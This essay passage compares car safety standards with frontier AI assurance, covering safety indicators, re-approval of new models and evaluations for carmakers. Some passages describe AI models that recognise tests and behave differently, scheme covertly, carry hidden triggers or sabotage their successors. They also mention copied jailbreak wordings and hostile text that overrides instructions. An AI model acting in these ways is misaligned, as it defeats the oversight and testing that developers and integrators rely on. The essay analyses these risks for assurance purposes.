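A safety performance indicator would require a developer to decide in advance which measurement would cast doubt on a claim. Suppose the claim is that outsiders cannot easily bypass a model's safeguards against weapons requests. Anthropic wants its internal testers to become better at finding bypasses than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for finding flaws. It could turn this goal into an indicator by counting the serious bypasses that outsiders find first and reviewing the claim if there are more than two in a quarter.

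Anthropic's threshold for automated research is already close to an indicator. One way a model can reach it is if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, so that two years' progress happens in one. If effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate. That number is precise, but deciding whether automation caused the increase still takes judgement.

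When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. An indicator should lead to this kind of revision to a published claim. With a full indicator, Anthropic would also have set in advance how many incidents, and of what kind, justify the change, and what it must do differently at the higher rating.

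### Re-approval after a change

Frontier developers release new models every few weeks or months, and they sometimes justify releasing one by comparing it with another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, says that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had rated as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. This approach saves work and is reasonable if the comparison covers the right properties. But it makes the case for Opus 5 depend partly on the assessment of Fable 5. If the incidents behind Fable 5.1's higher rating also cast doubt on that assessment, Anthropic should reassess Opus 5.

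A developer could make such links visible by recording which earlier claims each approval relies on. Linked records would also reveal simpler mistakes. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which gave the alignment risk as "low" although the detailed section gave it as "very low". The company published a dated note of the correction, and carmakers should also keep dated records of theirs.

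Some claims cannot carry over. Zhao gives the example of the claim that a training set contains no personal information. Training brings a new risk that the model will memorise its data, so developers have to replace this claim with a measurement of how well the model resists attacks that try to identify what was in the training set.

### Objections to the transfer

A general-purpose model has no fixed ODD, because customers may use it for almost anything. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this difficulty and note that the US aviation regulator certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It considers software only as part of a specific aircraft, because hazards depend on the setting. Applied strictly, that approach rules out certifying a model as safe for every use.

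A developer can still set limits, as nuclear engineers do when they design for the largest credible tsunami without predicting every wave. Anthropic similarly describes the attackers it has in mind for novel biological weapons, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent graduates of top PhD programmes. All five borrowings can work with such limits, although an agreement on evidence also needs an identified customer.

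Attackers, unlike tsunamis, adapt to safeguards. Suppose a developer tries 30,000 harmful requests and its safeguards block them all. If these were a fair sample of future requests, the developer could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 would get through. But once somebody publishes a wording that works, others can copy it, and its success rate may be close to 100%. The developer therefore can't rely on an assumption that users are well-intentioned or on an indicator based on the average block rate. It can instead measure how long skilled testers take to find a bypass and how quickly it closes the bypass. Lists, agreements and re-approval still work, since a newly discovered attack can trigger a review. Feakins, Habli and Morgan caution that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, so engineers have less practice in combining them.

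More damagingly, the model might recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic acknowledges that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Feakins, Habli and Morgan cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which extra training cut the rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing unintended goals, from over 10% to under 1%. If the training also made the model better at spotting tests, the real improvement would be smaller than measured. Repeating the same tests after an update would not reveal this, and a user who received the results as written assumptions would make the same error.

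Bloomfield and Rushby would rely less on the model. They set out the classical principles in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), and in their 2025 paper they call aligning opaque models an intractable problem. They want engineers to treat such models as untrusted and check their outputs from outside. This works well for the spoken lane change in example B. It is much harder for a model that writes research code, where they concede the checker would probably need AI too. Indicators can still help if they come from real use and are logged where the model cannot alter them.

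Carmakers can compare their safety targets with crash statistics, but frontier AI developers have no comparable record for AI-assisted pandemics. Feakins, Habli and Morgan observe that if risk combines probability and severity, even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe seems to make the risk infinite. They turn to the British principle that a company should reduce risk until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. This does not solve the problem, because no finite cost is disproportionate to the benefit of preventing an infinite harm.

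Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like a bomb because its core contains too little fissile material. Engineers can make that argument without an accident record. Evidence that a model cannot help design a weapon supports the same kind of argument. The argument is weaker for models because testers may miss an ability the model has, and it no longer applies once a newer model gains the ability. Developers can then use indicators to count near misses, but these do not give the probability of a catastrophe.

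| Borrowing | No fixed ODD | Deliberate misuse | Model recognises tests | No accident record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of matters | Survives, with worst cases in place of an ODD | Survives | Survives, with this problem as an entry | Survives |
| Written assumptions | Survive | Fail if they depend on users' good intentions | Weak if they rest only on tests | Survive for ordinary uses |
| Agreement on evidence | Survives if there is an identified customer | Survives | Survives if it covers more than test results | Survives |
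| Indicators | Survive for known uses | Survive if they measure the effort of a bypass | Survive if they come from real use | Survive for near misses only |
| Re-approval | Survives | Survives, with new attacks as triggers | Weak if it only repeats the tests | Survives |

Some frontier researchers doubt the value of safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan report that Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, expects safety cases to have bad "epistemic effects", making a company's reasoning worse, and would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer needs only one compelling case before "testing can stop". Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that a proper safety case requires gathering evidence throughout a system's life, and that the British military, whose standard Bowen and colleagues cite, keeps reassessing equipment until it goes out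 of service.

This answers Bowen and colleagues better than it answers Greenblatt. A company that wants to release a model has a motive to write a persuasive argument, however much evidence it collects. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise the danger of confirmation bias and want safety case writers to record "defeaters", or specific doubts about a claim, and then refute each one or accept it as a remaining risk. A developer that shares Greenblatt's doubts could still adopt most of the five borrowings without writing a full safety case.

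### Lessons from the gaps in the car standards

ISO/PAS 8800 excludes the development of AI that runs outside the vehicle, even when that AI selects the manoeuvre. Frontier assurance would have a similar gap if it started only at public release, because companies also use models internally. Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage by misaligned models to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could influence its successors. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an unreleased Anthropic model that scored 62.8% on a test of its ability to substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. UL 4600's "item" is a better basis for the scope of frontier assurance because it includes whatever materially affects safety.

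The few lines on alignment in ISO/PAS 8800 do not specify whose intent an AI system should follow. A frontier standard should specify whose instructions prevail when the developer, the integrator and the user want different things, and require tests of such conflicts. For example, a carmaker might instruct a model to avoid unnecessary stops, and a passenger might then ask it to stop but give no reason.

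Under the car standards, integrators also need evidence that only suppliers hold and have not agreed to provide. Placing the duty on whoever has the records would be more effective. The state laws put duties on developers, but the published frameworks and incident reports these laws require are a poor substitute for the failure rates that integrators need.

UL 4600 lets companies keep their safety cases and assessments private. Anthropic is more open, since it publishes its Risk Reports with some redactions and aims to have outsiders review them. However, Koopman and Widen warn that companies tend to interpret definitions in whatever way costs least. That warning applies strongly to the term "strong argument", which has no agreed test. Anthropic notes that companies may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. Bloomfield and Rushby expect evaluators to write a short "sentencing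 statement" that explains why a system is safe and in what conditions. Auditors in Illinois could publish a similar statement without revealing trade secrets.

The last gap is the speed of revision. Two years after ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, its successor is still at an early stage, whereas Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Even a month can matter, and Mowshowitz considers the gap between the August Risk Report's cut-off date and its publication long by current standards. But fast revision also lets a company drop a commitment within weeks, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. One solution would be to put lasting duties, such as re-approval, in a standard that changes slowly, and let an independent body update the tests and thresholds every few months.

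### Frontier evaluations as evidence for vehicle makers

Frontier developers could also supply evidence to carmakers. In their study of language models in cars, Feakins and colleagues list the developer's own evaluations as one way to carry out the adversarial testing that ISO/PAS 8800 suggests for alignment. Unlike the carmaker, the developer can run these evaluations with access to the model's weights.

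Many of the evaluation results, such as those on whether a model can help make a weapon, would be irrelevant to driving safety. Other evaluations could be useful with some adaptation.

| Frontier practice | What the carmaker could learn | What it would still have to test |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Whether the model can follow compound instructions, and how much it loses when it must answer quickly | Its own commands and speech recogniser, within its time limit |
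| Refusal tests | Which harmless requests the model tends to decline | Requests to stop, in the words its customers use |
| Attempts to bypass safeguards | Whether hostile text can override the integrator's instructions | Text that reaches the model in the car, such as a passenger's messages |
| Alignment audits | Whether the model conceals mistakes or has hidden triggers | Whether the car's checker blocks the resulting commands |

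The audits could add the most, because they may reveal faults that the carmaker has almost no chance of finding. Anthropic plans to assess Claude's behaviour systematically, drawing on interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings), and to check its auditing methods with adversarial testing. A carmaker should ask for the results of those checks as well as the audit itself. If one model in ten has a hidden trigger, and auditors find 80% of the triggers that colleagues plant as a test, a clean audit lowers the chance of a hidden trigger from 10% to about 2%. This assumes that accidental faults are as easy to find as planted ones. This evidence would help a carmaker choose between models, but it is far too weak to replace a checker.

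The robotaxi company in example A would benefit less. Its encoder does not follow instructions or refuse requests, so most of these evaluations do not apply, and the supplier may not run any of them. Interpretability might still help, for instance by showing whether the encoder represents a wheelchair user much as it represents other pedestrians.

Several carmakers could pay one independent evaluator to run a shared set of spoken commands on every new version of a model and publish the refusals and wrong replies. Each carmaker would then not have to persuade the developer to run vehicle tests, and would repeat only the tests that depend on its own microphones, software and vehicle.
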